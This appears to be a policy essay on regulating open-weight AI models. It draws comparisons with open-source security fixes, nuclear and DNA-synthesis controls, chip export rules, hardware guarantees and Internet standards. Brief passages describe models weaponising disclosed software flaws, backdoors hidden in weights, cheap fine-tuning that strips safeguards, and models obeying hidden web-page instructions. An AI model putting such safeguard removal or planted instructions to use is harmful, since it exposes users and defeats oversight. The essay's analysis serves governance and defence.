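| Reported flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

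Between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and learned of 532 more fixes, or one fix for every six or seven reports. The real repair rate is probably higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and others had only just received their reports. Some reports were false alarms, since more than 3,000 went to maintainers without an outside check.

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that there was "something fishy about the data", because so few flaws had fixes and Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic has since published details of the flaws whose disclosure period has ended. The outside firms it hired confirmed 94 per cent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. One published flaw, which Anthropic lists as critical, was in OpenSSL, even though OpenSSL had been audited and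 given more developers after Heartbleed 12 years earlier.

The long delays come mostly from a shortage of people. A serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds takes two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By contrast, companies that used another Claude model on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is mainly because the companies were fixing code they owned, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

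Maintainers also have to deal with reports from everyone else who uses AI. Daniel Stenberg and six other volunteers maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. They received 181 reports in 2025, about as many as in the previous two years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). Many AI-written reports describe problems that are trivial or do not exist, and CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) says each one can take hours or days to assess. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* notes that an OpenSSF working group is preparing guidance on handling them.

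Attackers can use the same abilities. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. Windows is closed software, so keeping source code secret offers limited protection against such a model. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, anyone could download a model able to build complete attacks.

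AI has largely solved the old problem of too few people reading open-source code, but it has put more pressure on the few who repair it. Anthropic expects software to become much safer in the long run, and OpenSSL's history after 2014 somewhat supports this. In the meantime, thousands of flaws have no known fix, and attackers with a good model can search the same public code for them.

### The same test for model weights

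Outsiders can look for faults in an open-weight model by trying millions of requests without the developer's permission and by studying how the model works inside. Within days of K3's release, British and American government testers found that its safeguards were weak.

But a fault in a model does not appear in a line of code that someone can read. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that uses the word "delve" too often. The cause might be a particular style of English in the training data, but outsiders without the data can only guess. Tests also cannot show that a model is free of a fault, because an untried request may trigger it. A backdoor like the one in xz would be harder to find in model weights, because there is no source code to check when something looks odd.

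Open-source software and open-weight models differ even more in how they are repaired. In open-source software, an outsider can send the maintainers a proposed change, called a pull request. The chipmakers Intel and AMD do this regularly so that Linux works well on their chips, which also benefits other users. Maintainers can read the change and judge what it will do before they accept it. Nobel and colleagues argue that maintainers can't do the same with weights, because nobody can confidently predict how changing them will affect the model. Developers can combine two fine-tuned versions by averaging their weights, but they have to test the resulting model to learn how it behaves.

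Open-source users who distrust the maintainers can also start a fork, a version they develop independently. After Heartbleed, Google and the OpenBSD project each forked OpenSSL. Nobel and colleagues think open-weight models do not allow true forks. Training compresses the data and discards much of it, so outsiders with only the weights of Llama 2 could not have rebuilt the model or used it to create Llama 3.

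That claim seems slightly too strong, because outsiders can fine-tune a model heavily or use distillation to train a different model on its outputs. But both methods carry over some of the original's faults, and distillation needs a lot of computing power. Most users will have to wait for the developer's next version, much as they would with a closed product.

The biggest difference is in the last step, installing the fix. A website operator who installed the Heartbleed fix protected the site and its visitors, so nearly everyone with a vulnerable copy had a reason to update. But if Moonshot publishes a version of a model that refuses to help with hacking, would-be attackers can keep the old version, and they have a reason to because they value its hacking ability.

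The letter's comparison therefore works for only some faults. If a model leaks private data, gives bad medical advice or obeys hidden instructions in a web page, its users suffer or lose customers, so they will want a corrected version, and public testing should help them get one. Public testing can also reveal that a model can help someone design a weapon, but it cannot remove that ability from copies people already have. The letter's signatories treat both kinds of problem as vulnerabilities that a broad community can find and repair.

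### Research and local defence

Supporters of open weights can answer that openness can improve safety without repairing every copy, because what researchers learn from one model can make the next one safer, whoever builds it. Nobel and colleagues note that outside experts cannot independently verify the safety of a closed model and have to trust the company. The signatories add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Being able to study a model openly is a real advantage, and it resembles the Franklin Institute's boiler experiments, which improved later designs without repairing the old boilers.

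Open weights also help people defend their own systems. Anthropic began Project Glasswing with about 50 partners, and most open-source maintainers were not among them. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 on their own code without an invitation, and a bank can do so without sending its code to another company. Companies that build products on AI told CDT that closed models change too often for them to keep their own software stable, and that built-in safeguards can interfere with testing that software.

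Developers of closed models can provide part of this. Anthropic lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards, and a developer could give selected researchers the weights. But the company would choose its own examiners and could withdraw their access. A government could also force it to withdraw access, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

These benefits are a stronger reason to publish some models than others. Much safety research can use models that are several months old, and defenders can use models well below the frontier to find many software flaws, so the case for publishing such models is good. The case is weaker for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because attackers would get it at the same time as maintainers who already have more reports of flaws than they can handle. Companies that depend on those maintainers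 could pay for more of them now, as they did for OpenSSL, and more flaws would then be fixed before such a model appeared.

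## Control of materials: nuclear technology and genetic engineering

People who want developers to withhold dangerous model weights usually cite nuclear technology and genetic engineering. In both cases, governments and scientists spread the technology for peaceful use while controlling a scarce or dangerous part of it.

Nuclear technology is probably not a general-purpose technology. Hospitals, navies and archaeologists use it, but most industries benefit only from the electricity it generates. Reactors supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, which coal, gas or sunlight could also generate. Genetic engineering is more plausibly a general-purpose technology, because it keeps improving and has led to inventions in medicine, farming and chemicals. But banks and haulage firms have no use for it, so it fits Bekar and colleagues' definition better than Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's. Restricting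 either technology therefore affected fewer industries than restricting AI as a whole would.

### Nuclear secrecy

The United States tried secrecy first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of the plants that produced it. The Act also restricted all information about making bombs, producing fissile material or using it for power. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. The Act stopped the United States from sharing this information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the wartime bomb.

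Vermeer writes that some American policymakers expected to keep their monopoly on nuclear weapons indefinitely. It ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb built with the help of designs that spies had passed on. Britain tested its own in 1952. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work.

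The physicists had no fissile material, which is much harder to get than a design. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so extracting that much would take about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium even if none were lost. It would also take a plant that can separate atoms differing in weight by little more than 1 per cent, and few companies make the parts for one.

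### Atoms for Peace and the inspectors

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, a policy called Atoms for Peace. Congress relaxed the 1946 Act the next year, and the United States began to supply other countries with research reactors, fuel and training. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons.

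Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament.

As Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, explains, the inspections rest on accounting for nuclear material, backed by seals, cameras and site visits. The basic sum is

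material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110. If inspectors find 102, 8 kilograms are missing, about enough for a bomb. The same check would not reveal a theft of model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Vermeer thinks Atoms for Peace probably accelerated proliferation, although the program also produced much of the system that now limits proliferation. India is the clearest example. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. India used plutonium made in the reactor for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports.

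Civilian enrichment technology also leaked. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a European enrichment project where he had worked, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also had bomb designs, but it still needed thousands of precisely made centrifuge parts. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying some of them, and Libya gave up its programme two months later.

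### Kennedy's forecast

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. No more than eight had them at the end of that decade. Vermeer counts ten countries that have ever had them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal, and notes that dozens of countries could have built or acquired them.

Inspections and export controls were not the only reason for this. American promises to defend West Germany and Japan gave those countries less reason to want bombs, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes. Kennedy also meant his figure as a warning to spur governments to act, so it is a doubtful estimate of what would have happened without controls. The controls did not stop North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But the scarcity of material made building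 weapons slow and hard to hide, which gave other governments time to object, bargain or offer protection.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified information and had worked out the principle from interviews and public documents. He thought that secrecy kept citizens from debating nuclear policy. The government sued, arguing that the information was "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it was created.

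Judge Robert Warren banned publication in March. He accepted that the article was not a set of instructions, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop the weapon faster. He reasoned that a mistaken ban would seriously infringe free speech, but that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

The ban lasted six months. During the case, a researcher on the magazine's side found similar information on the open shelves of a government weapons laboratory's library, where officials had put it by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. Because no appeals court ruled, it remains unclear whether the government may suppress dangerous information that a private citizen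 has worked out.

Nobody has shown that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb needs an ordinary nuclear bomb to set it off, so a reader would still have needed fissile material and years of engineering. The case therefore only weakly supports publishing model weights, because a downloaded model can do part of the work itself, while Morland only described a principle. Warren's concern about irreversible mistakes applies well to weights, although his ban failed.

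### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments. Berg later wrote that all academic and industrial laboratories observed the pause.

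About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most were scientists, but lawyers, journalists and officials also attended. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA experiments with precautions matched to the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, these included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this basis in 1976 and made them a condition of its funding.

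Researchers then tested the hazards and found them much smaller than they had feared. NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or left them to local committees. The first drug made with the technique, human insulin, reached patients in 1982. The DNA rules grew looser because researchers could establish by experiment how dangerous the work was, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor fear that licences for AI would grow stricter over time.

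The pause worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and their scientists worried about the same accident. The pause did not constrain anyone who wanted a weapon. Vermeer reports that five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus. The year before, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a large secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

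Agreement among scientists also weakened as the technique became easier. After the precise gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 appeared, scientists called for a pause on making heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from edited embryos. Other researchers had known about his work and did not stop him. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. When some scientists proposed another worldwide moratorium, many leading colleagues opposed it.

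### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In December an expert board that advises the US government recommended that the journals publish the teams' conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

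Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Nobody had a working system for sharing the details only with people who had a good reason to see them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were public by the end of June.

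By the time the board first gave its advice, the experiments were over and reviewers had read the manuscripts. The US government has since put more effort into reviewing risky experiments before they begin. The equivalent for AI is to decide on tests and limits before training, when the developer has not yet spent most of the money and there are no weights to leak.

The papers have not led to any known attack, but using them would have taken considerable laboratory skill. AISI has found that models now outperform experts at solving laboratory problems, which suggests that this barrier is getting lower.

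### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order synthetic DNA with a chosen sequence from specialist companies, or make it themselves with a benchtop synthesiser. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA an "outstanding" chokepoint for governing biotechnology. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

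The US government first recommended screening in 2010, as voluntary good practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding, under Biden's executive order on AI. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) describes screening as a way to manage AI's risks in biology. Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, which left the rules uncertain for 18 months. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June 2026.

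The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. A new synthesiser must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, partly by trying to get dangerous orders past them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

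Privately funded buyers are exempt. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to everyone. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in 2027. Major American synthesis companies also support a law that covers the whole market, because firms that screen now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

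王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises interviews in which biosecurity researchers pointed out other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that someone could divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States, that it does not cover synthesisers already in use, and that people can modify DNA without buying it. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about the international gap, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards.

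### What information and materials had in common

In both fields, the information spread through spies, independent discovery or deliberate publication, while governments and suppliers could monitor much of the material. Vermeer similarly concludes that controls on information are often necessary but not sufficient, and that effective systems mostly focus on physical things.

Secrecy may still delay others, and companies have kept the weights of many closed models private for years. But a restriction probably won't last if it depends on everyone who has a copy keeping it secret. A government that wants lasting control over AI should therefore look for the scarce materials that AI depends on.

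### Chips before training

Chips and data centres are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium and enrichment plants. Gomes cites a 2024 study led by Girish Sastry which argues that computing power is a good point of control because officials can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so officials have few suppliers to watch.

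A rough calculation shows how conspicuous training is. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and might average 40 per cent of that during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Biden administration's rule on closed weights, would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000,

where 8.64 × 10⁶ is the number of seconds in 100 days. An installation of that size needs tens of megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. By contrast, a few dozen chips with the same memory can run K3.

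The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but not consistently. In January 2026 it began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), it confirmed in May that the licence requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

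A company that could not import the chips could still rent them in a data centre abroad. The Commerce Department's export control bureau said that a rule effective 19 November 2026 would stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for such chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them, but exempts qualifying American-owned customers.

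Export controls on chips could slow the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models, which no American law on releasing weights could do. But whether a data centre needs a licence depends on where its customer is based, not on how dangerous the customer's model is or whether its weights will be public. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries technology in return for inspections. A similar bargain would give Chinese developers access to chips if they let outsiders test their models before release.

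### Chips after release

The November rule does nothing about models that are already public. It targets Chinese companies, so it would not stop an American criminal who downloads K3 and rents a server, or a foreign gang that already owns enough chips to run it.

Smuggling also matters more at this stage. Gomes cites a US criminal case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, too few for the training run above but enough to run more than a hundred copies of K3.

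The hardware needed for a given ability also shrinks. According to figures Gomes cites, the price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. This happened partly because chips became cheaper and partly because smaller models became more capable. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as quickly, so a limit on chips becomes less effective much faster than a limit on fissile material.

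### The case for governing the hardware

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues for building controls into AI chips. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards foreign providers and unmonitored local use. Such restrictions would also hurt countries that cannot train their own models. In one count he cites, only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with AI chips, so open weights are one of the few ways for the rest to build AI systems they control.

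He would rather add a tamper-resistant security processor to new AI chips, an idea known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. The processor could certify how much computing a training run had used without revealing the model or its data. Gomes proposes three initial rules:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only as certified copies on approved hardware.
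3. Chips confirm at regular intervals that they comply, and lose some of their abilities if they do not.

An international body modelled on the IAEA would check the records. It would investigate unusual patterns of computing and refer serious violations to governments, which could cut off the offender's supply of chips.

Gomes acknowledges that most existing chips would lack the processor and would stay in use for years, and that the plan depends on a handful of manufacturers cooperating. He also notes that most current systems for certified private computing run on ordinary processors, which in one test were on average about 12 times slower than AI chips. He accepts that restricting access can sometimes reduce risk, and that nuclear material, unlike software, can't be copied.

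Other researchers he cites object that governments could misuse the controls. Jai Vipra warns that a state could shut down computing it finds inconvenient, and Lennart Heim warns that a remote off switch could deter even allied countries from buying the chips. Gomes would therefore require several parties to approve any shutdown, much as more than one person must authorise the use of a nuclear weapon. He would also let the rules expire unless governments renewed them, give civil society groups seats on the oversight body, and have independent auditors examine the records.

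These safeguards address abuse, but Gomes's rules have other problems. The second rule would end open release for the most capable models, because they would run only as certified copies, and open release means that anyone can download and run a model. The first rule would miss the fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, which took only ten examples and less than 20 cents of computing in an experiment Gomes cites. His evidence of smuggling also counts against hardware controls, since smugglers could supply chips without the processor.

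His proposal is more convincing for training than for use. A security processor can count operations, and large training runs need so many that the count helps identify them. The count cannot distinguish a model helping a vaccine researcher from one helping a terrorist, because both uses may need about the same amount of computing.

For biological weapons, officials can also control a later step, the purchase of DNA, so closing the gaps in the screening of DNA orders would reduce the risk even from models whose weights are already public. A cyberattack requires only a model and a network connection, so for open models with dangerous hacking abilities, the last thing officials can physically control is the chips used to train them.

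## Internet standards made by many parties

When officials have no scarce material to control, a rule depends more on people choosing to follow it. This has worked on a very large scale for the Internet. Devices from rival companies and hostile countries can exchange data because their makers follow the same open standards, though few laws require it. Vermeer notes that some people want to govern AI by the same norms of openness and collaboration. Whether those norms would work for safety rules on open weights depends on why companies followed the Internet's standards.

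### How QUIC became a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the Internet's main technical standards. It has no formal members. Anyone can join its mailing lists, post a proposal (called an Internet-Draft) or object to someone else's.

One such proposal was QUIC, a set of rules for moving data between a browser and a website. The older Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) delivers data in a single ordered queue, so one lost packet delays everything behind it. QUIC carries several independent streams, so a missing piece of a photograph does not hold up the text. It also encrypts more of the connection and starts sending data sooner.

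Chromium's *QUIC, a multiplexed transport over UDP* gives the protocol's history. Google began work in 2012, tested QUIC in its Chrome browser from 2013 and brought it to the IETF in 2015. Until then, Google alone had decided how QUIC worked. The IETF's engineers separated the rules for carrying data from the rules for web pages, and replaced Google's own encryption with an existing standard, TLS 1.3. Their version began to diverge from Google's in 2017.

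The work on QUIC took almost five years, 26 face-to-face meetings and 1,749 recorded issues, according to *QUIC is now RFC 9000* by Iyengar, who edited the main documents and recalls heated arguments. The IETF's *Working Group Last Call*, a message asking for final objections, reports that after three and a half years the group had settled or proposed a solution to each of its 845 design issues. The IETF's steering group then reviewed the drafts. The engineers opened a public issue for each new objection and took the documents back for revision, according to the IETF's *Resolution of design issues identified during IESG Review* (2021). The document history in the IETF's *QUIC* shows that they posted a new draft on 14 January 2021 and the steering group approved it on 3 February.

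Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) groups do not make decisions by vote. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that the IETF has no members, so nobody can say who would be entitled to vote. Groups instead aim for rough consensus, which means that they have considered and answered every serious objection, even if the objector is still unhappy. To gauge opinion in a meeting, a chair may ask people to hum for or against an idea. Resnick advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a design, and why, rather than whether everyone is happy with it, since someone always objects. A hundred supporters may not be enough if five opponents have found a flaw that nobody has answered. Participants can appeal against a chair's decision. Resnick wrote partly because he thought groups were drifting towards majority rule, so practice does not always match the principle.

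The IETF also expects "running code", meaning working software that shows a design works. Several companies wrote their own versions of QUIC while the specification was still changing, and tested them against each other at hackathons. A Microsoft developer quoted in the IETF's *Innovative New Technology for Sending Data Over the Internet* (2021) said these tests exposed errors in the specification early.

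Nobody has to adopt a finished standard. W3Techs (2026) found in July 2026 that 40 per cent of websites supported HTTP/3, the version of the web's main protocol that runs on QUIC. The figure was 80 per cent among sites that used Cloudflare to manage their domain names and 38 per cent among those that used GoDaddy, so a few large providers probably account for much of the adoption. At an IETF meeting the same month, engineers presented data from the Firefox browser in which HTTP/3 accounted for about 17 per cent of page loads and closer to 30 per cent of all requests.

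### Rules from states and from single companies

States write technical standards too. At the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, governments hold the votes, and Vermeer contrasts its formal, more closed procedures with the IETF's. A state can also make a standard compulsory within its borders. A company, by contrast, controls the interface it publishes. OpenAI publishes the format in which programs send requests to its models, and many rivals accept the same format, but OpenAI can change it without asking them. QUIC was in a similar position before 2015.

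In the 1980s it was unclear whether the Internet's protocols, TCP and the Internet Protocol (together TCP/IP), would prevail. The International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies, promoted a rival set called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), and the US government told its agencies to buy OSI products starting in 1990. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) attributes TCP/IP's success mainly to free code. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid for a working version in the BSD operating system, whose code was open, and many others adopted it. Open code also helped TCP/IP prevail over IPX, a protocol from the software company Novell that was arguably better designed at first.

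This is an informed judgement from insiders, since Thaler and Aboba wrote for the committee that oversees the IETF's technical direction, but it rests on a few case studies. It gives some support to the Trump administration's view that open models could become global standards. However, they also found that security hardly affects whether a protocol succeeds at first, because attackers take little interest until many people use it. An open model's popularity would likewise be poor evidence that it is safe.

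### Who did what

The US government funded the Internet's early development and was one of its first customers. The National Science Foundation ran a national backbone network in the 1980s and told its regional networks to find commercial customers, which lowered costs. It withdrew its funding in 1995, and private companies took over. Engineers wrote the standards, companies built the equipment and paid many of the engineers, and non-profit groups such as the Internet Society supported the shared institutions.

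This division of labour also limited what governments could get. Vermeer reports that the IETF once refused an American request to change its protocols so that officials could lawfully read communications, arguing that the change would weaken security and privacy. A government that shared control over AI rules in the same way would have to accept losing some arguments about national security.

One part of the Internet, the assignment of addresses and domain names, needs a single authority. If two networks used the same numeric address, or two companies used the same domain name, data would go to the wrong place, so someone has to keep a master list. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit, kept it under a contract with NTIA, the agency that later held the 2024 inquiry into open weights.

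In March 2014 NTIA asked ICANN to bring companies, engineers and other interested groups together to plan an end to American oversight (ARIN, *NTIA Announces Intention to Allow the IANA Functions Contract to Expire*). NTIA's *Update on the IANA Transition* (2016) calls the resulting plan a milestone in a nearly 20-year effort to privatise the naming system. Some members of Congress feared that authoritarian governments would seize control, and four states sued to stop the transfer. On 1 October, Strickling (2016) announced in *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* that a federal court in Texas had refused to block it and that the contract had expired. Public Technical Identifiers, an ICANN affiliate, took over the IANA functions (Digital Watch, *IANA stewardship transition*, 2016).

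The critics' fears have not come true so far. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, and ICANN refused because it believed it had to stay neutral. But ICANN's power is narrow. It keeps a list that network operators use because everyone else uses it, and it has no authority over what people do online.

Governments reviewed the wider system of Internet governance at the UN in 2025 and adopted the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) by consensus on 17 December. The document reaffirms that governments, companies, engineers and civil society should govern the Internet together. It makes the Internet Governance Forum, which holds discussions but does not set rules, a permanent UN body. It also lists open AI models among "digital public goods" if they comply with privacy law and other applicable standards.

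The agreement was fragile. CircleID's *WSIS+20* reports that five days earlier governments were still disputing 55 of the 127 paragraphs, and that the United States had said it could not support the text. Russia and some developing countries wanted a larger role for governments. The compromise was to ask the forum to arrange a dialogue among governments in which everyone else can take part. The document did not settle the forum's long-term funding. Companies and civil society groups, whose participation is praised in the text, could not even observe the final negotiations.

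### Protocols for people who trusted each other

The Internet's early users were mostly researchers at universities, laboratories and military sites, and its designers gave little attention to hostile users. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, that this neglect created weaknesses that proved very hard to remove. The danger was already known in 1976, when an article they cite documented 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000 and recommended better security.

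In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. According to Bommasani and colleagues, he wanted to count the machines on the Internet, but lost control of the program, which infected 5 to 10 per cent of those machines within a day. It often infected the same machine repeatedly until the machine was too slow to use. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

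Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency funded the first computer emergency response centre, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, to collect reports of attacks and warn operators. The centre later described the FREAK attack on export-grade encryption.

The Morris worm only partly illustrates how early design choices persist. It exploited faults in particular programs, weak passwords, and computers set up to accept logins from each other without a password. Administrators could correct all of these one machine at a time. Faults in the protocols have lasted longer, because correcting them requires many organisations to change.

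In internet routing, networks announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and the original protocol gives the neighbours no way to check these announcements. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route. Its foreign provider passed the announcement on, and YouTube became unreachable in much of the world for about two hours. The IETF published a system of signed records for checking such announcements in 2012. By May 2024 the records covered just over half of the routes for the older and more common type of address, and many networks still did not reject routes that contradicted them.

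The naming system had a similar fault, because a computer asking for a website's address could not tell a genuine answer from a forged one. The IETF published the current method of signing answers in 2005. In 2024 fewer than one in ten names ending in .com used it.

### Whether safety could have come first

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should build safety into AI while its basic designs and rules are still easy to change. The history of Internet protocols suggests that this is difficult. Thaler and Aboba note that the early web could not keep credit card numbers confidential. Experts criticised how SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, established trust, but it spread because its rivals were harder to set up. If the Internet's designers had insisted on strong security, users might have chosen a simpler network with the same weaknesses.

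Vermeer sees the Internet as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to change when it is new, but by the time its effects are clear, it is hard to change. Vermeer therefore declines to say whether more government control at the start would have been better. The dilemma seems milder for AI, since people have been describing and testing for AI's dangers from an early stage.

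The lesson about early design also applies unevenly to AI. A developer can train each new model differently, without keeping the last one's faults for compatibility, so one model's design constrains later ones very little. But Thaler and Aboba found that protocols with security flaws survived when engineers could revise them, and a developer cannot revise weights that other people already hold. Bommasani and colleagues name greater control over deployment as one way frontier AI differs from the early Internet, but that difference applies only to closed models, not to open-weight ones.

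### Why companies follow voluntary standards

A phone that does not use the Internet Protocol cannot load a website or send an email, so its maker loses far more by ignoring the standard than by following it. The loss grows as more people join the network.

Thaler and Aboba think a protocol succeeds most easily when the people who must do the work are the ones who benefit. For example, a device that lets a whole office share one Internet address helps the office that installs it, whatever anyone else does. They contrast this with multicast, which sends one video stream to many viewers without a separate copy for each. Multicast never caught on between networks. It required support from every router along the path, and network operators paid for the change while the makers of video applications gained most.

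QUIC passes this test. Adopting it can make a website load faster, and websites without it remain reachable. Secure routing does less well, because a network operator that rejects false routes pays the whole cost of doing so, though this protects other people's addresses as well as the operator's own customers.

The test can be put as a formula. Suppose that following a standard costs a company *c* and brings it a direct benefit *b*. Suppose also that being able to connect with everyone would be worth *v*, and that a share *s* of the others already use the standard and can connect only with each other. The company gains by adopting it if

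*b* + *sv* > *c*.

If *c* is 10, *v* is 100 and *b* is zero, the company gains from adopting the standard when more than a tenth of the others have adopted it. Each new adopter raises *s*, which gives the remaining companies more reason to adopt.

### Safety rules for open weights

Now suppose that developers agree to test every capable model before publishing its weights, and one of them ignores the agreement. People can still download its model and run it on the same chips and software as its rivals' models, so *sv* is zero however many rivals comply. If the tests cost $2 million, add $500,000 to the value of the developer's reputation and prevent $50 million of expected harm to other people, society gains a net $48.5 million. But the developer loses $1.5 million, so it has a reason to skip the tests.

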